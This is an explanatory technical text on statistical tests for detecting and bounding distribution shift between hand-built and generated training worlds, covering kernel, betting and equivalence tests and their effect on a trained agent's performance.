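Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared separate and joint tests on images. Their main experiments used the MNIST digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs, each in ten classes. They simulated several kinds of shift in the test images:

- adversarial changes, which are small alterations designed to fool a classifier
- random noise at three strengths
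- rotations, translations and zooms, also at three strengths
- the removal of some or all images of one class
- combinations of these, such as keeping only one class and also distorting its images.

Most shifts affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. The researchers repeated each experiment on five random splits of the data, using 10 to 10,000 test images and a 5% significance level.

Before testing, they reduced each image to fewer numbers. They tried principal components, random projections and autoencoders (networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it), both trained and untrained, each with 32 numbers per image. They also tried the outputs of a classifier trained to label the images, either as ten class probabilities or as a single predicted class. For comparison, they ran tests on raw pixels and trained a domain classifier, the C2ST of the earlier section. These are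 the shares of simulated shifts that some of the combinations detected:

| Representation and test | 100 images | 200 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities, KS with Bonferroni | 47% | 51% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, KS with Bonferroni | 36% | 41% | 54% | 72% |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 43% | 45% | 61% | not run |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 28% | 32% | 55% | not run |
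| Predicted class, chi-squared | 22% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier, accuracy | 21% | 28% | 51% | 67% |

Separate KS tests on the class probabilities did best overall. The researchers were surprised that separate tests could perform about as well as MMD despite the heavy correction for multiple testing.

Removing images of one class is the tested change most like a wrong share of night worlds, and the averages hide how often it was missed. The best method detected it in 7% of runs with 200 test images, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000. Some of these runs were very hard, since removing a tenth of one of the ten classes changes only about 1% of the data. Still, a designer who wants to check the share of night worlds should test that share directly.

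The benchmark also found a real difference between MNIST's official training and test images. The split is supposed to be random, but the tests rejected that hypothesis. Many of the test images that the domain classifier identified as most distinctive were sixes, and averaging the sixes showed that those in the training set lean slightly to the right. A KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The researchers tested the same images in which they had found the pattern, which is normally risky, but a p-value that small leaves little doubt.

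The MMD test in the benchmark used a Gaussian kernel with the median rule. Learned and adaptive kernels have since outperformed it, so separate tests might not perform as well as a modern joint test. The domain classifier's weakness on small samples is better supported, because it also appeared in the results on the Blob benchmark.

The success of class probabilities is harder to carry over to worlds because the classifier had learned exactly the classes the images came from. The nearest equivalent for warehouses would be a network trained to recognise shelves, pallets and people, and it could easily miss a fault in how they move.

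### Putting the difference into words

A test of listed attributes misses differences in unlisted ones, but a language model can suggest attributes to add. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, showed GPT-3 five texts from each of two collections and asked it how the two groups differed. Repeating this with other texts gave 60 candidate descriptions. A second model, the verifier, then judged which text fitted a given description better in each of 400 random pairs, with one text from each collection. The method ranks each description by how often the verifier picks the text from the collection it was meant to describe.

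The researchers tried this on 54 pairs of collections whose differences people had already described. Without fine-tuning or a verifier, a smaller GPT-3 included a description close to the human one in its top five in 7% of cases. Fine-tuning and the verifier raised this to 61%, and a larger GPT-3 reached 76%. The 76% includes near misses, such as "sports teams" instead of "sports". In 57% of cases, the description had mostly the same meaning as the human one.

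For images, Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, built a similar system called VisDiff. One model writes captions for 20 images from each set, and GPT-4 proposes differences based on the captions. CLIP, a network that scores how well a text fits an image, then ranks the proposals using all the images. These are the scores on 150 pairs of image sets, with partial matches counting half:

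| Difficulty | Top description correct | A correct description in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (dogs or cats in a park) | 88% | 99% |
| Medium (SUVs or sedans) | 75% | 86% |
| Hard (yoga or meditation in the mountains) | 61% | 80% |

*ImageSet2Text* (2025) first builds a fuller description of each set and gives it to the proposer. It matched VisDiff's 99% score and improved on all the others.

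The task is easier with these image sets than with the warehouse designer's, because all the images in one set had the attribute and none in the other did. When Dunlap and colleagues swapped 30% of the images between the hard sets, so that about 70% of one set and 30% of the other had the attribute, the score for the top description fell from 63% to 49%. Night shares of 33% and 22% are much closer, so VisDiff would probably miss that difference more often. But the proposers in these studies are several generations old, and current models should do better at the proposing step.

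One finding from VisDiff matters to anyone building reference worlds. VisDiff compared ImageNet, a widely used set of photographs, with ImageNetV2, a newer set whose makers tried to repeat ImageNet's collection. Its top description of the newer photographs was that they came from Instagram, and ImageNetV2's pictures of dining tables more often showed people posing. The VisDiff researchers suspect these differences arose because the two sets of photographs were taken a few years apart.

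#### Sparse autoencoders

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, find differences between two collections of texts without a proposer. They use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into many features, most of which respond to one recognisable concept, such as dogs or an academic tone. They run each text through a language model, record which of about 61,500 labelled features become active, and subtract each feature's frequency in one collection from its frequency in the other. On film descriptions and chatbot answers with known differences, the top five features scored 0.75 and 0.8 out of 1 for similarity to the true difference. When comparing different chatbots' outputs, the method found larger differences than purely language-model-based methods, which cost two to eight times as much.

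The sparse autoencoder method can also look for features that occur together, which is necessary for detecting the fault where people appear only by day. The researchers hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The autoencoder recovered the combinations, while a language model that read the same texts found them only when the texts were in certain orders. The method works on text, so a designer would have to apply it to configuration files or written descriptions of the worlds. It is also limited to concepts that the autoencoder has learned.

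#### Why the final test needs fresh worlds

Suppose P = Q, and a language model proposes 60 yes-or-no attributes after reading 100 worlds from each side. If the attributes are independent and each is present in a third of worlds, the largest gap in the expected direction will typically be about 15 percentage points. Testing that attribute on the same worlds would give a one-sided p-value of about 0.01. Correcting for 60 tests isn't enough, because the model chose the attributes after seeing the data and nobody can count the patterns it passed over. On fresh worlds, the average gap for the same attribute is zero, and the designer has to correct only for the attributes in the final test.

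VisDiff's ranking uses all the images, including those the proposer saw, so its significance filter doesn't give this protection. In one comparison, however, Dunlap and colleagues did use fresh data. They found differences between two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion with one set of prompts, then checked them on images from a second set. The newer version produced more vivid colours with both sets.

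Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, split each collection of texts in half. A language model, guided by a stated goal, proposes differences from the exploration half, and a second model discards those that don't hold up on that half. People then label texts from the other half to test the remaining differences. On 300 synthetic problems, each with a more conspicuous difference as a distraction, GPT-4 identified the right difference 27% of the time with the second model's check and 8% without it. Leaving out the goal lowered these figures to 15% and 5%.

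On real collections, the researchers picked 21 promising differences for the final test and kept 13 after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 10%. They describe five in detail, and all five shrank on the fresh texts. For example, reviews of a low-cost airline mentioned a lack of legroom more often than reviews of its parent company did, by 38 percentage points on the exploration half and 16 on the fresh texts. Selection probably explains part of the drop, but people had also replaced the model as the judge.

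The split substantially reduces the warehouse designer's statistical power. With 100 fresh worlds on each side, a test of the share of night worlds alone would detect a fall from 33% to 22% only about 40% of the time.

### Testing again after every update

A generator changes when its developers retrain it or edit its prompts, so the designer may want to test it every day. If the daily tests were independent and run at the 5% level, a perfect generator would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. Using the same 200 reference worlds each day makes the tests correlated, which lowers that chance but also makes false alarms come in runs. For example, a reference sample that happens to contain too many night worlds will differ from a good generator's output day after day.

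Pooling the data doesn't solve the problem. If new worlds arrive on both sides every day and the designer retests all the data so far, the chance of a false alarm is about 19% by the tenth test and 37% by the hundredth, and it keeps rising towards 100%. A Bonferroni correction would work, but the designer would have to choose the number of tests in advance.

*Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2021) describes a test that the designer can check at any time. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against P = Q as the worlds arrive. The bets must be fair if P = Q, meaning that the expected wealth after each bet equals the wealth before it. The test rejects at level α when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% level.

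To see why this works, suppose the gambler stops betting once their wealth reaches 20. If P = Q, their expected wealth stays at 1. If the chance of having reached 20 were above 5%, the expected wealth would be above 20 × 5% = 1, which is impossible. This bound, called Ville's inequality, holds over all times at once, so the designer can check the wealth after each world and stop whenever they like.

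Shekhar and Ramdas bet with an estimate of the witness function based on earlier worlds. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing*, use a classifier instead. In the simplest version:

1. Toss a fair coin to decide whether the next world comes from the reference worlds or the generator.
2. Have a classifier trained only on earlier worlds guess which it is.
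3. Stake a fraction λ of the wealth on the guess. Multiply the wealth by 1 + λ if the guess is right and by 1 − λ if it is wrong.
4. Reject if the wealth has reached 20. Otherwise, add the world to the training data and repeat.

If P = Q, any classifier is right half the time, so the bet is fair.

For the generator that never puts people in dark warehouses, the best possible accuracy is 60%. Suppose the classifier has already learned the pattern. With λ = 0.2, each right guess multiplies the wealth, which starts at 1, by 1.2, and each wrong guess multiplies it by 0.8. After 150 worlds with 90 right guesses, the wealth is 1.2⁹⁰ × 0.8⁶⁰, or about 20.5, and the test rejects. A single test planned in advance for 150 worlds would have needed only 86 right guesses, so a test that allows looking at any time needs more right guesses to reject.

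With a stake of λ = 0.5, the same 90 right guesses would leave the gambler with 0.006. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore adjust λ after each bet according to the results so far. They can also bet more when the classifier is more confident. On 802 photographs of faces, their test needed fewer images than the sequential kernel test to tell one group of expressions from another.

Ramdas (2026), in *Log-optimal two-sample testing by betting*, shows that if each round reveals one reference world and one generated world, the logarithm of the wealth can grow on average by at most 2 JS(P, Q) per pair. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of P and Q from their equal mixture. For the night-and-people table, the limit is 0.094 per pair. To reach a wealth of 20, whose logarithm is about 3.0, even an ideal gambler would need around 32 pairs, or 64 worlds instead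 of 150. The improvement comes from betting heavily on dark warehouses with a person, which can only be reference worlds.

Ramdas constructs tests that approach this limit in the long run for any P and Q. In a simulation with four categories, whose shares were 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% in one distribution and the reverse in the other, one of the new tests rejected after 29 pairs on average, compared with 54 for the kernel test of Shekhar and Ramdas. When P and Q were equal, each of the six tests raised at most 47 false alarms in 1,000 runs of 1,000 pairs, within the 50 that a 5% level allows.

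A designer who plans to test only once should still use a permutation test. Ramdas proves that when the difference shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, a betting test's power falls to zero, while a permutation test keeps some power. But permutation p-values need a correction if the designer computes them repeatedly.

Drift takes longer to detect if the generator starts out good. A gambler who keeps staking 20% and guesses right half the time will be down to about 0.05 after 150 good worlds. If a fault then raises their accuracy to 60%, their wealth will take about 300 more worlds to reach 20, instead of 150. Resetting the wealth to 1 after every update would allow a new 5% chance of a false alarm each time. The designer can instead divide the initial wealth among ten gamblers, one starting at each of ten planned updates, and add up what they hold, which keeps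 the overall bet fair. Each gambler then has to multiply their share by 200 to trigger a rejection alone, which takes about 260 worlds at 60% accuracy.

The reference worlds may run out before that, since each can be used in only one bet. Podkopaev and Ramdas point to a last step for a designer who has to stop early, which adds power without adding false alarms. The designer draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and rejects if the wealth is at least 20U. With a final wealth of 12, this rejects 60% of the time.

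To monitor the generator over months, the designer could save the version that passed the original test and compare new worlds with that version's output instead of the reference worlds. Both samples can then be as large as the designer wants. This test detects any drift from the approved version, including changes that bring the generator closer to P.

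## Showing that two distributions are close enough

A generator has to be approved before a designer can monitor drift from it, and an ordinary two-sample test is a poor basis for that approval. Almost any generator passes when the test uses few worlds. With 20 reference worlds and 20 generated ones, a test at the 5% level passes a generator that makes only 10% of its warehouses dark, instead of a third, more than half the time. But every generator fails if the test uses enough worlds, because none matches P exactly. With 100,000 worlds a side, the test rejects a generator that makes 32.5% of its warehouses dark, instead of 33.3%, about 98% of the time.

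### Reversing the hypotheses

Drug regulators had the same problem with generic drugs, which must deliver about as much of the active ingredient to the blood as the original. *Statistical and regulatory considerations in assessments of interchangeability of biological drug products* describes the usual study, in which 18 to 60 healthy volunteers take both products, half of them taking the generic first, and researchers compare the concentrations of the ingredient in their blood.

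Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, showed that the method then in common use for establishing equivalence can fail a study because it is precise. Companies tested for a difference between two products at the 5% level. They concluded that the products were equivalent if they found no significant difference and the test had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect a difference large enough to matter. Suppose differences of up to 20 units don't matter. An observed difference of 10 units passes if its standard error is 6 but fails if its standard error is 2, although the second result is much better evidence that the true difference is below 20.

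Equivalence testing reverses the hypotheses instead. With D for the distance between the distributions and θ for the equivalence margin, they are:

- null hypothesis: D(P, Q) ≥ θ
- alternative: D(P, Q) < θ

Rejecting the null hypothesis now means approving the generator, so the significance level caps the chance of approving one that is too far from P. Approval is harder with a small sample and becomes easier with more data if the generator's distance from P is below θ, even if that distance isn't zero. Schuirmann interprets a failure to reject as meaning that equivalence hasn't been shown yet, and that a further study might still show it.

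For a difference in means, Schuirmann recommends two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out a difference of −θ or lower, and the other checks whether they rule out a difference of θ or higher. The products count as equivalent if both tests reject at the 5% level, which is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie between −θ and θ. Using this procedure in the 20-unit example reverses both conclusions.

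The procedure also works for the share of night worlds, but it needs a lot of data. With a margin of 10 percentage points and 200 worlds in each sample, a generator passes only if the samples differ by at most four night worlds. Even a perfect generator would pass only about 37% of the time.

Comparing averages is also not enough. *Assessing individual equivalence in parallel group and crossover designs* points out that two drugs with equivalent means can still have quite different distributions of responses. D likewise has to compare whole distributions to catch the generator that never puts people in dark warehouses.

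Robust tests also use a margin, but their null hypothesis is D(P, Q) ≤ θ and their alternative is D(P, Q) > θ. *On the Robustness of Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (Liu and Briol, 2024) develops one for cases where P has a density. With 500 draws, of which 1% or 5% were extreme outliers, the standard test usually rejected, while a robust test with a tolerance of 5% almost never did. The margin prevents rejections over negligible differences when the sample is large, but nearly every generator still passes when there are few worlds. A robust test is suitable for monitoring a generator that has already been approved, when the designer wants to be alerted only to drift that matters.

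### Liu and Gandy's kernel tests

Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, test closeness with MMD when there are two samples, and with the kernel Stein discrepancy when P has a density. Shuffling the labels can't set the threshold here, because it simulates P = Q and the null hypothesis is now that P and Q differ. Liu and Gandy offer two other ways to set it.

The normal version extends a test by Chen, Meintanis and Zhu (2021), in *Testing semiparametric model-equivalence hypotheses based on the characteristic function*, to samples of unequal size. It treats the estimate of MMD² as normally distributed and approves the generator if

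estimate of MMD² + 1.645 × its standard error < θ²

This approximation breaks down when θ is small. MMD is the length of the difference d between two mean embeddings, and the samples give d plus some sampling error e. The squared length of d + e is

|d|² + 2 d·e + |e|²

Only the middle term is approximately normal. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and the last term in proportion to 1/n, so the middle term dominates if d stays fixed and the samples are large enough. But false approvals are most likely for a generator at the margin, where |d| = θ. If θ is small, the middle term is also small there, and the last term, which is far from normal, dominates. Liu and Gandy add that the usual estimate of the standard error can be too small, which makes approval too easy.

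The bootstrap version relies on the triangle inequality. Let P̂ be the distribution that picks one of the reference worlds in the sample at random, and Q̂ the same for the generated worlds. MMD is a distance, so a detour through the samples can't be shorter than the direct route:

MMD(P, Q) ≤ MMD(P, P̂) + MMD(P̂, Q̂) + MMD(Q̂, Q)

The designer can compute the middle term, with self-pairs included. The outer two are sampling errors, and resampling shows how large they tend to be:

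1. Draw 200 worlds with replacement from the 200 generated ones, and compute the MMD between this resample and the original sample.
2. Do the same with the reference worlds, and add the two distances.
3. Repeat many times and take the 95th percentile of the sums, η.
4. Approve the generator if the observed MMD is below θ − η.

If the true distance is θ or more, the observed distance can fall below θ − η only when the two sampling errors add up to more than η, which happens at most 5% of the time. This guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, unlike that of a permutation test. The test loses power because the inequality allows for the worst case, in which both errors reduce the observed distance by their full length. Sampling errors rarely do this, so η is usually larger than necessary.

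Liu and Gandy ran each of their experiments 100 times at the 5% level. The simplest used the Stein discrepancy and two normal distributions with different means. With 200 draws and margins corresponding to shifts of 0.1 to 0.6 standard deviations, the normal version approved too often near the margin, especially when the margin was small. The bootstrap version controlled errors better but was less likely to approve distributions that really were close.

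They then used MMD to compare images of handwritten 1s with a mixture of 1s and 3s. The normal version again approved too often, which they attribute to the images' 784 dimensions. Both versions controlled their errors on a 50-dimensional probabilistic model, where the normal version approved identical distributions every time and the bootstrap version did so slightly more than 80% of the time. With 100 runs, an error rate of 5% is hard to distinguish from one of 8%, so error rates slightly above the intended level could have gone unnoticed.

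### Choosing the margin

Both versions take θ as given, but an MMD value has no natural unit, and nobody has a feeling for whether 0.1 is too much. For drug trials, Schuirmann says such limits should be set by experts in medicine, "not by the statistician!" According to RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, FDA guidance from 1992 required the ratio of the two products' averages to lie between 80% and 125%, and doctors can argue about whether 20% less of a drug would harm a patient.

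The distance also depends on the kernel. The generator that never puts people in dark warehouses is 0.2 from P under the kernel that matches worlds exactly, but only 0.08 under the Gaussian kernel, so a margin of 0.1 would include it only under the Gaussian kernel. The designer therefore has to fix the feature map, the kernel and the bandwidth before choosing θ. The median rule conflicts with this because it picks a new bandwidth for every pair of samples. The figures below all use the exact-match kernel on the four kinds of warehouse (night or day, with or without a person). With this kernel, MMD is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two distributions' shares of each kind.

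#### A margin from the test's power

Liu and Gandy suggest working backwards from power. Suppose any generator within a distance θ′ of P should pass at least 80% of the time. By the triangle inequality, this margin is enough:

θ = θ′ + η₉₅ + η₈₀

Here η₉₅ is the η of the bootstrap test, and η₈₀ is the 80th percentile of the same sums. In the paper's main examples θ′ is zero, so the guarantee covers only a perfect generator. With 200 warehouses in each sample, the percentiles are about 0.166 and 0.134, so θ is 0.30. The generator with no people in its dark warehouses is at 0.2, below θ, and would count as equivalent to P.

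This is circular, because a margin should depend on which differences matter to the designer, but this one depends on which differences the sample can resolve. With 20,000 worlds in each sample, the margin falls to 0.03, although the robot's needs are the same. When θ′ is zero, the rule has both faults of the ordinary test. A small sample produces a margin wide enough for bad generators to pass, and as the sample grows the margin shrinks towards zero, so every imperfect generator eventually fails. Liu and Gandy prove that the second fault occurs, and leave a more intuitive interpretation of the margin to future work. The formula is more useful for planning, where the designer fixes θ first and solves for the number of worlds.

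#### A margin from the reference sample

A tolerance set from the distance between two random halves of the reference sample would also reflect only sampling noise. The designer might choose it because it seems unreasonable to ask for a closer match than the reference worlds achieve among themselves. With halves of 100 warehouses, the distance averages about 0.11. But both halves come from P, so the true distance between their distributions is zero, and the estimate of MMD² without self-pairs averages exactly zero over all possible splits.

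Splitting by origin can be more informative. *Physicochemical and functional characterization of MYL-1501D, a proposed biosimilar to insulin glargine* bases its equivalence margin on how much the original insulin varies between production lots. Patients already receive insulin from different lots, which is a reason to accept that much variation. Warehouses built by two teams from the same floor plans could serve as the lots. If the teams' worlds differ by more than chance, it makes little sense to require generated worlds to match the intended ones more closely than the two teams' worlds match each other.

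A team's mistake, such as forgetting the people, would widen the margin. Drug regulation has a precedent for limiting this risk. RAPS reports that, for drugs where small changes in dose can do harm, the FDA advised companies to meet both limits scaled to the original drug's variability and the fixed limits of 80% to 125%.

#### A margin from a deliberate change

The easiest margin to defend comes from a change that the designer can judge directly. In their simulations, for example, Chen and colleagues choose a benchmark difference, such as a shift in the mean, simulate 5,000 draws, and use the resulting distance as the margin.

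The warehouse designer can set θ using the existing reference worlds. Suppose a night share 10 percentage points too low would be just tolerable. The designer reduces the weight of the dark reference worlds from 33.3% of the total to 23.3%, then computes the MMD between the weighted and unweighted samples, which gives a θ of about 0.108. Colleagues who disagree with this value can discuss how large an error in the night share is tolerable.

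Unfortunately, the same θ admits every other difference of that size. Moving half of the people out of the dark warehouses and into bright ones gives a distance of 0.10, just inside the margin, and a designer who can live with fewer nights may not be able to live with that. Liu and Briol describe this problem for robust tests: a margin wide enough for every tolerable kind of contamination also takes in differences that nobody had in mind. In a robust test these extra distributions only cost power, but in an equivalence test they are bad generators that can pass. The designer should therefore simulate several faults, including the ones that would be worst for the robot, and keep θ below the distance of every intolerable one. (Measuring what each change does to a trained agent would give the word "intolerable" a firmer meaning.)

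The designer also has to write down the margin θ before looking at the generated worlds. *What to make of non-inferiority and equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2018) discusses researchers who failed to do so. The usual worry is that choosing the margin afterwards raises the rate of false approvals. This is plausible because a large enough margin would let the generator pass at any observed distance.

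### From margin to verdict

Suppose the designer settles on θ = 0.108 for the overall mix and plans a separate check on people in dark warehouses, where the margin is too loose. The samples contain these worlds:

| World | Reference | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Night, with a person | 20 | 18 |
| Night, nobody | 47 | 44 |
| Day, with a person | 40 | 44 |
| Day, nobody | 93 | 94 |

The observed MMD is 0.027, which is very small for samples of this size, and an ordinary test does not come close to rejecting P = Q. But the result is inconclusive because η is 0.166, which makes θ − η negative, so the generator could not have passed the bootstrap test whatever the observed MMD. A calculation beforehand would have shown that 200 worlds from each distribution were too few for this margin.

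The designer can still report an upper bound on the generator's distance from the intended distribution. Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that researchers should report such a bound instead of a verdict, because a fixed margin is so hard to justify. For the bootstrap test, the bound is the observed distance plus η, here 0.193, which is the smallest margin at which the generator would have passed. The true distance is below this bound with roughly 95% confidence, which is just enough to rule out a generator that never puts people in dark warehouses.

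Campbell and Gustafson object that such a bound lacks the formal standing of a test, because the reported margin is chosen so that the data reject the hypothesis. Koobs and Koning reply that the bound should be judged by its use in decisions. If the harm from a mismatch grows with the distance, a bound on the distance also bounds the harm. The designer has to choose the 95% confidence level in advance, but Koobs and Koning also develop bounds that remain valid when the level is chosen after seeing the data. These bounds use e-values, which average at most 1 under the null hypothesis, like a gambler's wealth in a betting test.

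The normal version would have approved the generator on the same counts, since its left-hand side is 0.0048, below the θ² of 0.0116. This approval need not be a mistake. By a rough calculation, with 200 worlds in each sample, this version would pass a generator exactly at the night-share benchmark about 5% of the time, which is the intended rate, and a perfect generator about 30% of the time. The approximation seems to hold up with four kinds of world and a fairly wide margin. With hundreds of features or a much smaller θ, Liu and Gandy's experiments favour the bootstrap. The designer can check whether the approximation is adequate by drawing many samples from the reweighted reference worlds and counting false approvals, but has to choose the version before testing the generator.

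Testing more worlds would show whether the generator is close enough to P without relying on the approximation. The table gives rough thresholds for the observed MMD at θ = 0.108. By the same triangle inequality, an observed MMD above θ + η shows that the generator is too far from P.

| Reference worlds | Generated worlds | Close enough below | Too far above | Ordinary test rejects above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
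| 200 | 200 | never | 0.274 | 0.137 |
| 600 | 20,000 | 0.046 | 0.169 | 0.057 |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 0.091 | 0.124 | 0.014 |

With 200 reference worlds and an unlimited supply of generated ones, even a perfect generator would pass about 1% of the time. If the designer builds 400 more reference worlds and generates 20,000 worlds, a perfect generator passes about 85% of the time. The designer would then approve a generator with an observed distance of 0.025. An observed distance of 0.10 would again be inconclusive, even though an ordinary test would reject P = Q.

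The last row is realistic only if P is a program that can produce worlds on demand. In that row, an observed distance of 0.05 would make both the ordinary test and the equivalence test reject. Together, these results mean that the generator differs from P, by about as much as if its night share were five points too low, but is close enough to approve. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* notes that the two tests can reject in any combination.

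## Whether a detected difference harms the trained agent

The distance between P and Q doesn't measure how the difference affects the robot. A two-sample test can reject because the hand-built warehouses place shelves on a 10-centimetre grid, although the grid may have no effect on how the robot learns. The generator that never puts people in dark warehouses is much closer to P, yet a robot trained in its worlds may hit someone.

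### How far the average return can change

The return is the total reward an agent collects in one attempt at a task. Take a fixed policy, meaning a fixed rule for choosing actions, and write V(w) for its expected return in world w. Its average returns under P and Q differ by the sum of (P(w) − Q(w)) V(w) over all worlds. If every return lies between a and b, then

|average return under P − average return under Q| ≤ (b − a) × TV(P, Q)

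The worlds that are more common under P have a total probability that is higher under P than under Q by TV, and the worlds that are more common under Q have a total that is higher under Q by the same amount. The gap is therefore largest when the policy earns b in every world of one group and a in every world of the other. *COBALT* (2026) derives the same inequality for functions between −C and C, whose range is 2C, and applies it to the action choices of two policies. *Tractable Optimality in Episodic Latent MABs* (2022) compares one policy in two models of an environment, as here, but its bound is twice as large because it sums the absolute differences in probability without halving them.

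For the generator that never puts people in dark warehouses, TV is 0.2, so the robot's success rate can differ by at most 20 percentage points between P and Q. The actual gap is probably much smaller. Suppose the robot succeeds in 40% of dark warehouses with a person, 80% of dark empty ones, 80% of bright ones with a person and 90% of bright empty ones. Its success rate is then 80.7% under P and 83.7% under Q, a gap of 3 points.

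Irrelevant differences make the bound even looser. If every reference world has its shelves on the grid and no generated world does, TV is 1, and the bound allows the success rates to differ by up to 100 percentage points.

The bound also applies only to a single policy tested on both distributions, whereas the designer wants to know what happens when the robot trains on Q. If training on Q always found the best policy for Q, the robot's return under P would fall short of the best possible by at most 2(b − a) × TV. The best policy for P has a return at most (b − a) × TV lower under Q than under P. The best policy for Q does at least as well under Q, and its own return is at most (b − a) × TV lower under P. Training often stops short of the best policy, so the actual shortfall may exceed this limit.

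MMD on features can't replace TV in the bound. It can be zero even when the features leave out something that affects the return, such as the dynamics. If the features record everything that matters, the gap is at most MMD times the norm of V in the kernel's function space. But nobody knows that norm for a trained robot, whose success may drop abruptly when an aisle becomes slightly too narrow. In the example, the exact-match kernel gives a bound of about 8 points, after subtracting a constant from V, which leaves the gap unchanged. Calculating this bound requires the four success rates, and the designer could use those to calculate the 3-point gap directly.

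A classifier also doesn't provide the upper limit on TV that the bound requires. An accuracy of 58% implies only that TV is at least 0.16, apart from sampling error.

### Training on the wrong levels

Garcin and colleagues measured how much a shifted training distribution can harm an agent. Their agent searches a grid for a goal and sees only the tiles around itself. Some tiles are lava, which ends the attempt if the agent steps on it. Moss tiles are more common near the goal and lava tiles are more common far from it, so a good agent heads for moss.

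The researchers made 512 starting levels with this pattern and kept another 2,048 for testing. They trained the same kind of agent for the same number of updates on levels from different sources:

- Two methods used only the starting levels. Uniform sampling chose them equally often, and prioritised level replay (PLR) favoured levels where the agent's predictions of its own return were most wrong.
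- Three generators ignored the target distribution. Domain randomisation drew each level's parameters uniformly from fixed ranges, RPLR applied PLR's priorities to such random levels, and ACCEL made small edits to high-priority levels. A variant, ACCEL-D, began with the 512 starting levels and then edited freely.
- VAE-DRED fitted a generative network to the starting levels and made new ones by interpolating between pairs of them. The agent trained only on starting levels at first, and the generated ones entered gradually. EL-DRED kept this schedule but used ACCEL's edits instead of the network.

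The table gives the share of test levels that each agent solved, averaged over five training runs, along with two measures of shift.

| Source of training levels | Held-out levels | Edge cases | Hard levels | ShiftGap | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE-DRED | 95% | 87% | 46% | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| EL-DRED | 89% | 80% | 34% | −0.08 | 0.16 |
| PLR | 79% | 45% | 10% | −0.07 | 0.29 |
| Uniform sampling | 77% | 40% | 13% | 0 | 0 |
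| ACCEL-D | 57% | 41% | 13% | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Domain randomisation | 49% | 46% | 16% | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| ACCEL | 36% | 31% | 6% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| RPLR | 29% | 19% | 2% | 0.18 | 0.46 |

Agents trained on levels from generators that did not account for the target distribution did worse on held-out levels than agents trained on only the 512 starting levels. Agents trained with VAE-DRED did better, with the largest lead on the edge cases and the hard levels. The 448 edge cases follow the moss-and-lava pattern but have almost no chance of appearing among the starting levels. The 216 hard levels have nine times the area of the training levels.

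ACCEL's agent solved only 34% of the starting levels, but it had not failed to learn. It did well on the levels that ACCEL made for it, so it had learned a different task. The usual generalisation gap, which subtracts the agent's score on held-out levels from its score on the starting levels, was close to zero because the agent did badly on both. Garcin and colleagues therefore introduced the ShiftGap:

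ShiftGap = average return on levels as training samples them − average return on the starting levels, all weighted equally

Returns in this task lie between 0 and 1, so ACCEL's ShiftGap of 0.66 is very large. By the return bound, this gap can't exceed the total variation distance between ACCEL's levels and the starting ones, so that distance must be at least 0.66.

The ShiftGap can mislead in both directions. The warehouse robot that succeeds in 83.7% of generated worlds and 80.7% of intended ones has a ShiftGap of 0.03, but this may only mean that the generated worlds are easier. An agent that does badly everywhere can also have a small ShiftGap. RPLR's was 0.18, although its agent solved the fewest held-out levels. That figure is also very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.45 across runs.

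The researchers measured the shift directly by calculating how often each type of tile occurs at each shortest-path distance from the goal. They averaged these frequencies over the levels used in training and over the starting levels, then took the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two averages. This feature map works well because it records what the agent needs to learn, which the researchers knew from having designed the task. Because the measure compares only averages, it would miss a generator that matched them but combined the tiles wrongly within each level.

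Among the seven sources with some shift, the ranking by divergence nearly matches the ranking by held-out performance. But PLR and ACCEL-D have the same divergence, 0.29, and PLR's agent solved 79% of the held-out levels while ACCEL-D's solved 57%. PLR only changed how often the agent saw each intended level, whereas ACCEL-D also added levels that could break the pattern.

Uniform sampling had no distribution shift but still did worse than VAE-DRED, because its agent trained repeatedly on the same 512 levels and overfitted to them. A designer who rejects a slightly wrong generator and trains on 200 reference worlds instead could therefore end up with a worse robot.

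### Mismatches that helped or did little harm

An agent can even do better when it trains in a different environment from the one where it is tested. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) built small versions of PacMan, Pong and Breakout and calculated the probability of every move from one state to another. They added random noise to these probabilities, which made some previously impossible moves possible. They then tested two groups of agents in the noisy game, one trained in that game and the other in the original.

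Across 60 variants of the games, agents trained without noise often scored higher in the noisy game than agents trained with noise. The effect also appeared with a more meaningful change, when PacMan agents trained against ghosts that moved at random and then faced ghosts that could teleport. The best policy for the noisy game can't score lower in that game than a policy learned in the original, so the agents trained with noise must not have found it. Plausibly, a good policy was easier to learn without noise and still worked when noise was added.

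The advantage tended to disappear when the two groups had explored different combinations of states and actions, although the correlation was modest (absolute value 0.43 for PacMan and 0.26 for Pong). This matters for the warehouse because a robot that never meets a person in the dark can't try out responses to that situation. The experiments mostly used simple learners that store a separate value for each state and action, so they are weak evidence about robots controlled by neural networks.

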